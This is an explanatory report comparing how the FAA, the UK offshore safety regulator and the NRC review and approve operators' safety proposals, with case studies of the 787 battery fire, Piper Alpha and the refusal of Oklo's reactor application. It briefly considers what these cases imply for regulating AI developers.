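The most detailed public account of an issue paper comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates air accidents. Boeing applied for a type certificate for the 787 in March 2003. In September 2004 it told the FAA that it intended to use lithium-ion batteries as the main battery and to start the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. No large airliner had permanently installed rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. The FAA reviewed its battery rules and found that they did not sufficiently cover the ways lithium-ion batteries can fail.

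The FAA set out its concerns in Issue Paper SE-9, dated March 31, 2006. Makers of phones and electric vehicles had already run into safety problems with these batteries. The cells contain a flammable liquid and are more prone than older types to thermal runaway, a self-sustaining rise in temperature and pressure.

The FAA develops special conditions with the applicant's full participation, but it also has to consult the public. It published nine proposed requirements for the 787's lithium-ion batteries in April 2007 and issued the final version that September, effective in November. The 787 received its type certificate in August 2011. Under the 2014 order, an issue paper of this type can be closed once the FAA has published the proposed conditions, and the formal rulemaking then takes its place.

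Boeing went ahead with its design before the rule was final. The FAA had approved its first certification plan for the electrical system in December 2005, three months before SE-9. By June 2007 Boeing's suppliers had redesigned the battery after a fire at a supplier's building and finished testing the new version. Some work ahead of the final rule is probably unavoidable when a regulator writes a rule for a design that is still in development, but by the time the public could comment, Boeing had already invested heavily in one solution.

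### When a special condition becomes a template

A special condition legally applies only to the project for which the FAA wrote it, but in practice it often becomes a template. When the FAA has already issued a condition for the same feature on another project, its order directs staff to repeat the exact words.

The issues lists give later applicants the same starting point, which is language the FAA has already accepted, though the FAA still decides whether it fits. Some airliners have a small control stick beside each pilot instead of a large column in front, and the standard rule on pilot forces does not suit it. The FAA's *Q3 2025 Transport Airplane Issues List* (2025) cited two earlier special conditions for such sticks and invited applicants to request similar ones by letter. By March 2026, the entry stated that applicants "can propose" conditions similar to recent ones. The release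 notes call this only an updated description, so it may not have changed much in practice.

Templates also change with experience. The 2026 entry on rechargeable lithium batteries cites two later special conditions as models and omits the one from 2007. It also cites a draft advisory circular that gives a means of compliance. The FAA treats non-rechargeable lithium batteries separately. It issued *Special Conditions* (2017) for those on the 787-9, and its 2026 list includes four later conditions of the same type for applicants to follow.

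The FAA may eventually turn a recurring special condition into a general rule. For example, it used to write special conditions for how automatic flight controls affect the loads on an aircraft's structure. Since Amendment 25-152 to Part 25, an applicant can comply with a new section, 25.302, instead. This gradual approach lets the FAA learn from several designs before it sets a rule for all of them. But the first applicant helps write language that will also apply to its competitors, and a mistake in that language can spread to other aircraft before anyone finds it.

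Some technologies have no template yet. In its 2026 list, the FAA classes machine learning as an emerging technology, which means it has no standards or guidance on the subject. It asks applicants who plan to use machine learning to consult a specialist office.

### Aircraft with no rules of their own

A special condition fills a gap in an existing set of rules, but for some aircraft, such as airships, the FAA has issued no set of rules. Under section 21.17(b), it can assemble a certification basis for these aircraft from the parts of the rules for aeroplanes, helicopters, balloons, engines and propellers that it finds appropriate. It can also adopt new criteria if it finds that they provide an equivalent level of safety.

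The FAA has used this power for electric air taxis that take off vertically like a helicopter and then fly on wings. In 2024 it published separate criteria for Joby's JAS4-1 and Archer's M001, after consulting the public on each. In 2025 it issued general guidance for this class of aircraft, so later applicants again have a model to follow. The FAA has to make many more judgements for these aircraft than for an airliner, because deciding what is "equivalent" means comparing aircraft that can fail in quite different ways. It could still draw on decades of rules for wings, rotors and engines.

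### Hazard classes and how much proof they require

For aircraft systems, the FAA also sets the risk criterion. Section 25.1309 requires that the worse the effect of a failure, the less likely it must be. The rule expresses this in words such as "extremely improbable", and the guidance gives numbers:

| Hazard class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Noticeably smaller safety margins or a heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
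| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Usually the loss of the aircraft and multiple deaths | 1 in 1 billion |

A catastrophic failure must also not result from any single fault, however unlikely.

The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation in the guidance. Historically, serious accidents from operational and airframe causes occurred about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. The guidance assumes that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divides the total equally among them:

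10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The number 100 is arbitrary. An aircraft with 1,000 such failures, each just within its limit, would be ten times as dangerous as intended.

An invented example shows why the class matters so much. Suppose that a sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours. If losing its signal would be a major failure, one sensor is just good enough. If the loss would be hazardous, the manufacturer needs a second sensor. On a one-hour flight, the chance that two independent sensors both fail is

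10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

But the sensors may share a weakness, such as icing. If one failure in 1,000 disables both, the chance of losing the signal is about 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is low enough for a hazardous failure but ten times too high for a catastrophic one. If the second sensor is a backup that mechanics check only every 1,000 hours, it will be broken without anyone knowing about 0.5 percent of the time on average. That alone brings the chance of losing both to about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Depending on the hazard class, the manufacturer might be finished or might have to redesign the system.

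The manufacturer proposes the class for each failure. It lists what each system does, considers how each function could fail, judges the effect on the aircraft and calculates the probabilities. The FAA reviews and accepts the assessment. On the 787, Boeing classed a battery venting smoke and fire as catastrophic, and one venting smoke without fire as hazardous. It concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire, so it designed protections to make overcharging a one-in-a-billion event. In Boeing's analysis, an internal short circuit would produce smoke but no fire, so it had to meet only the limit of one in 10 million.

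Boeing's evidence for that limit came from about 14,000 similar industrial cells made by its battery supplier, GS Yuasa, none of which had failed. The strength of this evidence depends on how long the cells had been running. If nothing has failed in N hours of use, the true failure rate is below about 3/N per hour with 95 percent confidence. A 787 battery has eight cells, so to meet the limit, each cell must fail less than once in 80 million hours. Demonstrating this takes about 240 million cell-hours without a failure, which 14,000 cells would accumulate in about two years of continuous use. To support a battery failure rate of one in a billion hours, they would have to run for nearly 200 years. Service data might therefore have been enough for the hazardous class but could not have been for the catastrophic one. Even the two-year figure assumes that the industrial and aircraft cells were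 used in similar ways and environments, and the NTSB found that GS Yuasa's analysis had not compared either.

Boeing also relied on one development test from November 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a nail into a cell at the temperature of a typical flight to cause a short circuit. The cell released smoke, but the cells next to it did not. Investigators later had a similar test done at the battery's maximum operating temperature, 158°F, and thermal runaway spread to every cell.

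In January 2013 a battery caught fire on a 787 parked in Boston, and another failed in Japan about a week later. The FAA then grounded the 787s on the US register until their operators modified the batteries. In *Boeing 787 Battery Fire*, the NTSB traced the Boston fire to an internal short circuit in one cell that spread to the neighbouring cells. It blamed Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of such a short circuit and the FAA for not noticing this flaw in the design.

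The FAA's special condition had seemed to cover this, because it required a design that ruled out "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". But according to the NTSB, Boeing and FAA representatives testified at a hearing in April 2013 that they had considered only failures that vented both smoke and fire to be relevant. The FAA had written a strict rule and then accepted a reading that made it much weaker. A regulator that writes the rule can lose much of the benefit if it does not examine the assumptions behind the means of compliance as closely as the rule itself.

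### Who makes the findings

The FAA delegates the checking of most of this work under 49 USC 44702, and since 2005 it has had a standard programme for delegating to whole organisations. Boeing joined the programme in August 2009. Engineers it employs, whom it calls authorised representatives, can find on the FAA's behalf that a test or report meets the rules, but they cannot issue a type certificate. According to the FAA's *Issue Paper Process* (2010), a delegated organisation cannot approve issue papers either, although it must supply the company's position when the agency asks. It is therefore fairly clear in law that the manufacturer's employees may judge compliance with the rules, but only the FAA can settle a dispute about what the rules require.

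Before the 737 MAX accidents, the FAA and the industry wanted to delegate more. *The FAA and Industry Guide to Product Certification* (2017), which the agency wrote with the trade associations AIA, AEA and GAMA, aimed to "maximize delegation". At the time, either the FAA or its delegates took part in nearly every compliance check. Under the guide's future goal, "Applicant Showing Only", the FAA would accept a competent company's data without its own staff or the delegates reviewing them. The agency would use the time saved to work on riskier matters and audit the company's processes. Like the NRC's narrower role for its advisory committee, this works only if someone can tell in advance which items are routine. The FAA had regarded the 787 battery as part of a redundant system and therefore not critical, and it had never audited GS Yuasa before the fire.

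Congress, however, restricted delegation in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Except for routine tasks, the act bars the FAA from delegating findings of compliance on an airliner's critical design features until it has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human behaviour, such as how quickly pilots will recognise a failure. A feature is critical if its failure could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. The FAA must also approve each person a company selects to act on the FAA's behalf, and companies may not interfere with those people's work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without the pilot's direct input. The act also required the FAA to re-examine the assumptions behind amended type certificates.

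Under these limits, the FAA can delegate the findings again once it has validated the assumptions. The limits also depend on the hazard class, which the manufacturer proposes first. If the manufacturer classes a failure as major when it should be hazardous, it has to prove less, and the FAA may delegate more of the checking. The FAA can correct the class, but only if its staff examine the assumptions behind it. Its 2026 issues list includes an issue paper for this purpose, which specifies what applicants should document about how they expect pilots to recognise and respond to failures.

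## Offshore rules: safety cases that a regulator must accept

In Britain, an offshore platform cannot start production until a regulator has accepted its safety case. The law lists what the case has to cover but leaves most of the content to the operator. The regulator therefore has to judge a long document about one installation without a detailed rulebook to check it against.

### Piper Alpha and the end of the old rules

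On 6 July 1988, an explosion in the gas compression module of the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a fire that destroyed the platform, and 167 men died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in November 1990 that the underlying causes were poor communication and weak management control. The energy secretary summarised his findings to Parliament on the day he reported (Hansard, 1990).

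Government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found faults. Its operator, Occidental, had paid a fine over an earlier accident in which its permit-to-work system, which controls who may work on which equipment, broke down. A government investigation later listed possible failings in the same system as a factor in the 1988 fire. Frank Dobson, for the opposition, said that there were eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations and that Cullen had found their work "superficial to the point of being of little use". More inspectors would presumably have helped, but Cullen also thought that the inspection system focused too little on how Occidental managed safety.

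Until then, inspectors had enforced one set of rigid rules on every installation, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991). Cullen's main recommendation was that each operator should write a safety case and submit it to the regulator. He also wanted most of the new regulations to set goals, and a single regulator within HSE to enforce them. HSE's offshore division started work in April 1991 (Barrell 1992). The first safety case regulations were made in 1992 and took effect on 31 May 1993, according to HSE. By November 1995 HSE had accepted a case for every installation in UK waters, according to Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster*.

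The 1992 regulations required operators to resubmit their safety cases every three years. A 2005 revision ended that requirement, replaced the safety case for a new design with a simpler notification, and dropped the specific requirement for numerical risk assessment. The current regulations date from 2015 and implement a European directive that followed the Deepwater Horizon blowout. They cover the open sea, while the 2005 version still applies to estuaries and sea lochs. The regulator is now the Offshore Major Accident Regulator, a partnership between HSE and the government's offshore environmental regulator.

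### From design to acceptance

*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* require the operator to send the regulator a design notification well before anyone builds a platform. The notification must describe the chosen design, the alternatives the operator considered and the reasons for its choice. The operator must send this early enough to take account of anything the regulator raises within three months. The regulator has to reply, even if only to state that it has no comments.

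The operator does not have to agree with those comments. HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, a guide for inspectors, explained that an operator could consider a comment and do nothing, but risked HSE later finding its safety case unacceptable. The regulator can therefore only advise while changes are cheapest, and gains a veto once the operator has spent most of the money. A sensible operator will still take the early comments as a warning.

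The operator of a production platform must submit its safety case at least six months before the platform starts operating, and the owner of a mobile drilling rig at least three months before moving the rig into place. The case must show that the company's management system will ensure it complies with the law, that its arrangements for audits are adequate, and that it has identified and controlled every hazard that could cause a major accident. The case must also include any safe operating limits given in the design specification. For a mobile rig, these include the worst weather in which it can operate safely. The regulator accepts these limits as part of the whole safety case, whereas the NRC makes a reactor's limits a separate part of the licence.

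HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2021) sets a 180-day timetable for assessing a production platform's case. In the first 15 days, staff do an initial review and return any case that has little prospect of acceptance. Specialists then assess the parts in their own fields. HSE's *Safety Case Topic Specialist Assessment Templates and Guidance* lists 16 fields, including well engineering, human factors and diving. A specialist who finds a problem writes it up as an "assessment issue", which managers approve before it goes to the operator for a formal answer. The specialist can send back an inadequate answer. Near the end, an assessment manager drafts a recommendation, and a separate official makes the decision. The operator then revises the case to include what it and HSE agreed during the assessment.

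According to the inspectors' guide, acceptance means that the case contains the required information, that its demonstrations are not deficient, and that there is no obvious evidence of serious lawbreaking that the operator has not planned to put right. Acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe". To "demonstrate" something is to show it rather than prove it, and the guide tells assessors to use professional judgement "rather than extensive scrutiny". Assessors do not check during the assessment that the platform matches its description, so HSE regards a deliberately misleading case as a serious offence.

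### Following, changing and reviewing the case

Once the regulator has accepted a case, the operator must follow the procedures in it that affect safety or the environment. Failing to do so is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The operator has a defence if following the procedure would have been bad for safety and there was no time to revise the case. The inspectors' guide reserves enforcement for significant breaches and advises operators to set realistic limits. Criminal liability also gives operators a reason to promise less or to write vaguely, so assessors have to watch for both.

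The operator must keep the case up to date. A revision that makes a material change takes effect only when the regulator accepts it, and the operator normally has to submit it three months ahead. The regulations give a few examples of material changes, such as moving a production platform, but no general test. The operator therefore has to judge first whether a change is material, with less guidance from the rule itself than a reactor licensee gets from the eight criteria of 10 CFR 50.59.

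Well operations have a lighter procedure. The company must notify the regulator 21 days before it starts drilling, and can go ahead unless the regulator objects. The notification must include a report by an independent well examiner and explain how the company responded to it. The regulator does not have to decide on every well, but drilling can therefore go ahead even if no inspector has read the notification closely.

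The operator must also carry out a thorough review of the whole safety case at least every five years. Under HSE's *The Offshore Thorough Review Process And Summaries Inspection Guide* (2019), the operator should re-examine the basic assumptions, look for the effects of ageing, compare the installation with current standards for new installations and consult the workforce. The operator then has 28 days to send the regulator a summary. The regulator acknowledges the summary and may use it to plan inspections, but does not assess or accept it.

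HSE's *Thorough Reviews* adds that when an operator submits a material change, HSE assesses only the parts of the case that cover the change. An operator can therefore run a platform for decades on a case that the regulator assessed in full only once. Under the 1992 regulations, operators had to resubmit the case every three years, which created far more paperwork but also meant that the regulator saw the case regularly. The regulator now relies more on inspections to notice outdated cases, and can order a review if it suspects that a case no longer matches the platform.

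### When the regulator is not satisfied

The regulator's simplest power is to withhold acceptance, without which the platform cannot legally operate. The regulator can also demand more information, and the operator must then make any changes to the case needed for acceptance.

After acceptance, the regulator can direct the operator to revise the case, but it must explain why it thinks each revision is necessary and allow at least 28 days. If the regulator finds the revisions unacceptable, it can suspend the case, and the operator must then shut the installation down. The regulator can also ban operation by notifying the operator that its measures against a major accident are insufficient. Unlike the NRC under its backfit rule, the regulator does not have to publish a cost-benefit analysis first, although cost is relevant because the operator's legal duty is usually to reduce risks to as low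 as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

An operator can appeal against the regulator's decision to the Secretary of State, who must appoint someone to decide the case. Either side can insist on a hearing, which takes place in private, and both can call evidence and cross-examine witnesses. The decision stays in force during the appeal, so an operator cannot keep a platform running by appealing.

The regulations allow appeals against refusals, directions and suspensions, but not against acceptance, so workers who think the regulator has accepted a weak case cannot appeal. They can report their concerns confidentially. The case must also describe how the operator consulted their safety representatives.

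### What the assessors look for

Under HSE's assessment principles, assessors expect the operator to start with a systematic search for major accident hazards, including combinations of events such as a gas leak followed by a failure to shut off the supply. The operator must then estimate how likely each accident is and how much harm it would do. It can use a quantitative or qualitative method, but must explain its choice.

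The principles warn that an analysis can understate a risk in two ways. The first is to split the risk into many small ones. If an operator ignores every accident with a yearly probability below one in 100,000, and there are 50 such accidents just under the cut-off, their combined yearly probability is nearly one in 2,000. The second is to average the risk over time when nobody is exposed to it. If a technician spends 18 days a year on an unmanned platform and has a one in 20,000 chance of dying there each year, the risk looks low. At the same rate, a full year on the platform would carry a risk of about one in 1,000, which is the most that the offshore industry has typically tolerated for an individual.

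A platform that meets this figure must still reduce its risks until they are ALARP. Since 2005 the regulations have required the safety case to show compliance with safety law in general, not ALARP specifically, but HSE said this did not lower the standard because ALARP is part of that law. Under its guide for inspectors, a demonstration is deficient if "further risk reduction measures are reasonably practicable". An assessor can therefore object by pointing to a worthwhile improvement that the operator has not made, without showing that the platform is dangerous.

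Usually the operator relies on established good practice to show that it has done enough. When it uses cost-benefit analysis instead, the test is whether the cost C is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If N is the expected number of deaths averted, V the value placed on averting one death and F the disproportion factor, the operator should adopt the measure unless

C > F × V × N

HSE's 2006 principles put the value of preventing a death at £1 million. Offshore, they treated 6 as the minimum disproportion factor, the multiple by which a safety measure's cost must exceed its benefit before an operator can reject it. In effect, an operator had to be willing to spend at least £6 million per death averted.

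Suppose an operator is considering an extra shutdown valve on a gas pipeline, at a cost of £700,000 (the risks and costs in this example are invented). It estimates that a fire fed by the pipeline will happen once in 5,000 years and kill 40 people, an average of 0.008 deaths a year. The valve would prevent three-quarters of those deaths, or 0.006 a year. Over the platform's remaining 25 years, that comes to 0.15 deaths averted, worth £150,000. Six times that is £900,000, more than the valve costs, so the operator should fit it.

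The answer is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption | Deaths averted | Benefit | Six times the benefit | Fit the £700,000 valve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fire in 5,000 years, 25 years left | 0.15 | £150,000 | £900,000 | Yes |
| One fire in 10,000 years, 25 years left | 0.075 | £75,000 | £450,000 | No |
| One fire in 5,000 years, 10 years left | 0.06 | £60,000 | £360,000 | No |

An operator could avoid the expense by halving its estimate of how often fires happen, and few outsiders could easily tell that the lower figure was wrong. HSE therefore asks assessors to be particularly careful when an operator uses numbers to justify leaving out a safety measure. If good engineering practice favours the measure, the operator has to explain its decision in detail. The operator in the last row might still have to fit the valve if comparable platforms already have one.

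The disproportion factor is also a matter of judgement. According to a paper circulated by UKOPA (2025), the association of Britain's onshore pipeline operators, the courts have given no authoritative guidance on the factor and HSE has no formula for it. In the same paper, the starting point for nuclear workers is a factor of up to 3, half the offshore minimum. The offshore figure is higher partly because one accident can kill many people, but an operator could spend quite different amounts to meet the same legal duty, depending on which factor it used.

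The fire estimate can at least draw on data. HSE keeps a database of offshore oil and gas leaks. During thorough reviews, it asks operators how much equipment of each type they have, so that analysts can turn the number of leaks into a rate. AI developers have no comparable record of how often a given capability leads to serious harm.

### Independent verification

The regulator accepts a safety case based on what the operator has written, so the regulations also require independent verification of safety-critical equipment. Equipment is safety-critical if its failure could cause or substantially contribute to a major accident, or if its purpose is to prevent or limit one, as with a gas detector or a fire pump. The operator lists this equipment and hires a verifier to examine it, first to confirm that it is suitable and later that it is still in good condition. The verifier may not examine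 anything it has been responsible for, and must be independent enough of the operator's management to stay objective.

The verifier reports its tests, findings and recommended repairs to the operator. The operator must act on the reports, record what it did, and note any reservation the verifier has about the equipment list or the verification scheme. When the operator submits its safety case, it must include a statement, made after considering the verifier's reports and reservations, that the equipment list and the maintenance scheme are suitable. The regulator does not routinely receive the reports, but its inspectors can ask to see them.

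Before Piper Alpha, the government had more control over who did this work. Potter and Holroyd (2017), in *Offshore critical barrier identification; management of their continuing suitability and their verification*, trace the practice to a certification scheme introduced in 1971, after the loss of the drilling rig Sea Gem. The government appointed and audited six certifying authorities, and each operator chose and paid one of them. Under the present system, the operator must make sure its verifier is competent. The change may be smaller than it sounds, since the four main verifiers today were all certifying authorities. But a verifier works for the operator and, unlike an FAA delegate, does not make findings on the regulator's behalf. According to the inspectors' guide, the verifier had no duties of its own under the 2005 regulations, so HSE takes action against the operator if verification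 fails.

Inspectors test a verification scheme by following individual hazards through it. In the pilot project that Potter and Holroyd describe, a team of HSE specialists read an installation's safety case and verification records and chose two or three potentially disastrous events. For each, they looked for a clear link from the hazard to the equipment meant to control it, the performance required of that equipment, its maintenance and the verifier's tests. Inspectors then questioned the verifier and the operator's staff, onshore and offshore.

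They found that verifiers did not always have an up-to-date view of these links. A verifier can test every item on the operator's list and still not notice that something is missing from it. Potter and Holroyd give the example of Interocean 2, a rig that sank while being moved at around the time of Piper Alpha. The analysis of whether it would stay afloat assumed standard damage from a ship collision, but the towline failed and shifting cargo sheared off deck vents that led into a very large central space. The paper is better evidence of how verification can fail than of how often it does, because it gives no figures, the pilot deliberately looked for weak points, and Potter and Holroyd both worked for HSE.

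### Australia and Norway

Australia also requires an accepted safety case before an operator can run an offshore facility. Its regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), can attach conditions to its acceptance. NOPSEMA's *ALARP* (2022) gives guidance on the same reasonable-practicability test. The operator must submit a revised case for acceptance at least every five years, so NOPSEMA must decide again, whereas the British regulator only receives a summary. In Norway, operators apply to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority for consent at certain stages, such as starting up a platform or keeping it in use beyond its planned life, rather than submitting a safety case for acceptance. Mobile rigs need an "acknowledgement of compliance". In granting either, the authority expresses confidence that the company can work within the rules but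 does not approve the company's documents. Norwegian operators also set their own acceptance criteria for major accident risk, a say that operators in Britain mostly lack.

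## Decision records: how often regulators question, amend or refuse

The NRC, the FAA and Britain's offshore regulator can all refuse what an operator proposes, but the rules don't show how often they do. The NRC's quarterly reports to Congress make it fairly easy to find out how many licensing requests it receives and how quickly it handles them, but the number that fail is much harder to find.

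### Amendment requests at the NRC

Operators of US power reactors submitted 113 licence amendment requests from April to June 2026, according to the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. Staff completed 79 reviews, issuing a final safety evaluation for each.

| Quarter | Requests submitted | Reviews completed | Requests open at the end | Reviews completed on schedule |
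|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 98 | 111 | 192 | 94.6% |
| October–December 2025 | 100 | 41 | 256 | 90.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 145 | 124 | 278 | 60.5% |
| April–June 2026 | 113 | 79 | 310 | 93.5% |

The NRC's table has no column for denials and leaves withdrawn requests out of the completed total, so it can't be used to calculate a refusal rate. It does allow a rough estimate of how many requests drop out. The NRC's *Status Report* for April to September 2025 lists 201 open requests at the end of 2024. Over the next 18 months, operators submitted 607 more and staff completed 488 reviews, which should have left 320 open. Only 310 were open, so perhaps ten requests left the queue in some other way, such as withdrawal. The estimate could be off by a few dozen, because a request joins the queue only when staff agree to review it, usually about a month after it arrives. Any denials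 that came with a safety evaluation would be among the 488 completed reviews.

The NRC reports in much more detail on the speed of its reviews. In May 2025 it cut its standard limit for reviewing an amendment from 24 months to 12. Staff also set a schedule for each request, usually shorter than the limit. In early 2026 they missed 49 of these schedules, mostly by a few days. The reports show Congress when a review finishes a week late, but not whether the operator got what it asked for.

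When an application is missing something NRC staff need, they send the operator a formal request for additional information. They sent operating reactors 69 of these questions from April to June 2026, including 11 that only asked the operator to confirm something. Reactors had 310 amendment requests and 140 other requests open at the end of June, so staff had asked about one question for every six or seven open requests. Fuel facilities received 103 questions, with only 15 requests open. The NRC was reviewing new uranium enrichment plants, which probably explains much of the difference, since there is more to ask about a new plant than about a change to an old one. These counts exclude questions staff ask in meetings or while examining a company's files.

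### Two programmes with no refusals

Under 10 CFR 50.69, licensees can apply to sort equipment by how much it matters to risk and treat it accordingly. Between 2014 and September 2025 they submitted 73 applications, counted by reactor unit. The NRC had approved 67 and was still reviewing the other six, according to its *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. Another programme lets a plant extend some of the repair deadlines in its technical specifications to as long as 30 days if a real-time risk calculation supports the extension. The NRC had approved 65 of the 71 applications to that programme and was reviewing the other six.

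All 132 decisions across the two programmes were approvals. The NRC might approve whatever it receives. Weak applications may also be rare, because both programmes are voluntary, so a plant that expects trouble need not apply, and later applicants can learn from earlier ones.

The same NRC report has an example of this kind of learning. Several licensees wanted to use a risk-based method for repairing and replacing certain pressure equipment. The agency published a notice on the lessons from plants that had tried the method, and reminded licensees that its quality assurance rules still applied. The agency said later requests were better. If it eventually approves all of them, the final count won't show the problem or the notice that helped to fix it.

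### Two audits of the review process

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's License Amendment Request Acceptance Review Process* (2018) examined the first check that staff make on an amendment request. "Acceptance" here means only that the request is complete enough for staff to start reviewing it. The auditors read the agency's guidance, interviewed staff and outsiders, and compared staff reports with the licensing database. Between October 2016 and June 2018, staff completed 561 of these checks, 485 of them within the target of 25 working days. In 18 cases the licensee supplied extra material.

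The auditors concluded that the checks were generally timely, consistent and well supported, though most of their evidence concerns timeliness. Dates were mismatched in 88 of the 561 records, nearly always by three days or less, because one employee compiled the reports by hand and nobody reviewed the work. The auditors did not test whether the database was reliable. Their stated aim was to examine how the agency accepts and rejects requests, but they do not report how many it rejected.

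The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Use of Requests for Additional Information* (2021) examined how reviewers use these requests in licensing the storage of spent nuclear fuel. The auditors interviewed staff, agency lawyers, equipment vendors and NEI, and read questions and answers from several kinds of application. Reviewers must explain in each question what is missing, why the staff need it and which regulation requires it. A senior reviewer and several managers check each question before it goes out, and the head of the division must approve a second round.

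The auditors judged the process effective and efficient, but found that staff disagreed about when to use it. They asked 25 project managers and technical reviewers whether to send a question about a regulatory requirement that matters little to safety. Fifteen said yes, six said no and four were unsure. Some project managers thought reviewers asked questions out of curiosity, while some reviewers felt managers were stopping them from asking. A serious disagreement could delay a case for weeks.

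Both sides have a point. Questions about trivial requirements take time from more serious ones, but a reviewer who skips a legal requirement is in effect rewriting the rule. The number of questions an agency sends therefore depends partly on which view prevails inside it. Industry representatives told the auditors that the process was "helpful" and "not overly burdensome", which is some evidence that it was not wasteful. It is weak evidence of rigour, since companies would presumably also be happy with a regulator that asked too little.

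### The refusal of Oklo's reactor

In January 2022 the NRC refused an application from Oklo, a Californian company, to build and run a 1.5-megawatt reactor called Aurora at Idaho National Laboratory. *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022), the NRC's letter to Oklo's chief executive, gives the reasons.

Oklo applied in March 2020. Staff found large gaps in the application, but instead of holding it back they tried a new two-step review. In the first step, which they expected to take five months, Oklo would supply enough information for them to plan the full review. They settled one of the four topics in this step, the question of which regulations applied, and began to treat another, quality assurance, as part of safety classification. That left two topics open:

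- The maximum credible accident is the worst accident that a designer considers believable. Oklo had a new way of choosing it, but did not explain in enough detail how it reached its results.
- Safety classification determines which equipment has to meet the strictest requirements. Oklo asserted that Aurora needed no equipment in this class to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material.

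Oklo may have been right about its equipment, because a very small reactor produces much less heat than a large one. But much of the rest of the review depended on these two answers, and staff did not want to commit many resources to it without them. Staff held public meetings, examined company documents and sent formal questions. In December 2020 Oklo asked them to pause. The following July it submitted two general reports on its methods, which staff found too conceptual for anyone else to apply. Staff listed eight areas that needed more information and held three meetings about them. The revised reports Oklo submitted in October 2021 contained "no new substantive information", according to the letter.

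The NRC denied Oklo's application under 10 CFR 2.108, which allows denial when an applicant fails to answer a request for information in time. It chose this ground because it could not set a schedule for the full review. It made no finding on whether the reactor was safe, and Oklo was free to apply again. Oklo had to show that its method worked, so the staff did not have to show that the design was dangerous. This put the regulator in a strong position, but the refusal still took "almost 22 months", according to the director of the NRC's reactor office (NRC (2022)).

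The letter gives only the agency's side. Oklo had the right to demand a hearing, according to the NRC's formal notice, *Oklo Aurora Combined License Application* (2022). In a statement carried in POWER's *NRC Dismisses Application for Oklo Advanced Nuclear Reactor* (2022), the company said it was eager to keep working with the agency on this project and others.

Oklo has since also sought approval from the Department of Energy, which can authorise some reactors itself. In June 2026 the department approved a preliminary safety analysis for an Aurora plant at the same laboratory (World Nuclear News, *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor*, 2026). A month later it cleared a separate Oklo test reactor in Texas to start up (World Nuclear News, *Oklo cleared to start up test reactor*, 2026). The October rule may let Oklo reuse results from such reactors in a later application to the NRC (Patel,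 *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*, 2026). Oklo has also continued to work with the NRC, which finished reviewing the company's design criteria in April 2026. The NRC had refused for lack of information, so these later approvals don't show that the refusal was wrong.

Under its usual procedure, the NRC might never have refused Oklo's application. Staff would have listed the gaps, given the company up to about six months to fill them, and offered it the chance to withdraw if it could not. A withdrawal would have left the NRC with one fewer denial on its record, even though the facts about the reactor were the same.

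### How one refusal rate can fit two regulators

A low refusal rate is therefore ambiguous. In the invented example below, two regulators each receive 100 proposals, 40 of which have a serious fault.

| | Strict regulator | Lax regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty proposals received | 40 | 40 |
| Withdrawn after questions | 20 | 0 |
| Corrected before a decision | 15 | 3 |
| Refused | 4 | 5 |
| Approved with the fault | 1 | 32 |
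| All proposals decided | 80 | 100 |
| Refusal rate | 5% | 5% |

The strict regulator approves 76 proposals, one of them faulty, while the lax regulator approves 95, about a third of them faulty. They would look equally demanding if judged only by their refusal rates.

Counting withdrawals would help, especially if the regulator also published the reasons. But a company may withdraw because its plans have changed or because the review is slow and expensive. It would be more useful to compare the first version of each proposal with the approved one and record which limits became stricter. Even this can mislead if the regulator has a reputation for strictness, because companies will fix their proposals before submitting them, and the regulator will then have few withdrawals, corrections or refusals on record.

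The best test is for independent experts to re-examine a random sample of approved proposals. In a sample of 20 from each regulator, they would find about seven faulty approvals by the lax regulator on average, and probably none by the strict one. The chance that all 20 of the lax regulator's approvals would be sound is less than one in 1,000. This assumes that the experts can recognise a serious fault, which is easier for a coolant pressure limit than for an AI capability threshold.

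An AI regulator would also make far fewer decisions. With about a dozen developers, each revising its thresholds perhaps once a year, a single refusal would change the annual refusal rate by about eight percentage points. Outsiders would learn more from reading the first and final versions of each threshold than from that rate.

The NRC's figures may not hold offshore or in aviation. By 1995 HSE had accepted a safety case for every installation in UK waters, but that total does not show how many cases it first sent back or how much they changed. A useful offshore count would show separately how many first submissions the regulator accepted, returned and rejected. Such a count could be more informative in Australia than in Britain, because Australia's rules require NOPSEMA to decide on each facility's case repeatedly.

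In aviation, the number of refused certificates would be a poor measure of how often the FAA objects, because a project that does not satisfy the agency usually stays open. A better measure would be the number of issue papers the FAA closed against the applicant's stated position, which someone with access to the files could count.

### Staff to do the reviewing

A regulator with fewer or less knowledgeable reviewers can question proposals less closely. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the NRC hired 117 permanent employees and lost 290, according to its status report. Most of the net loss came in the second half of the year, when it hired 12 and lost 175.

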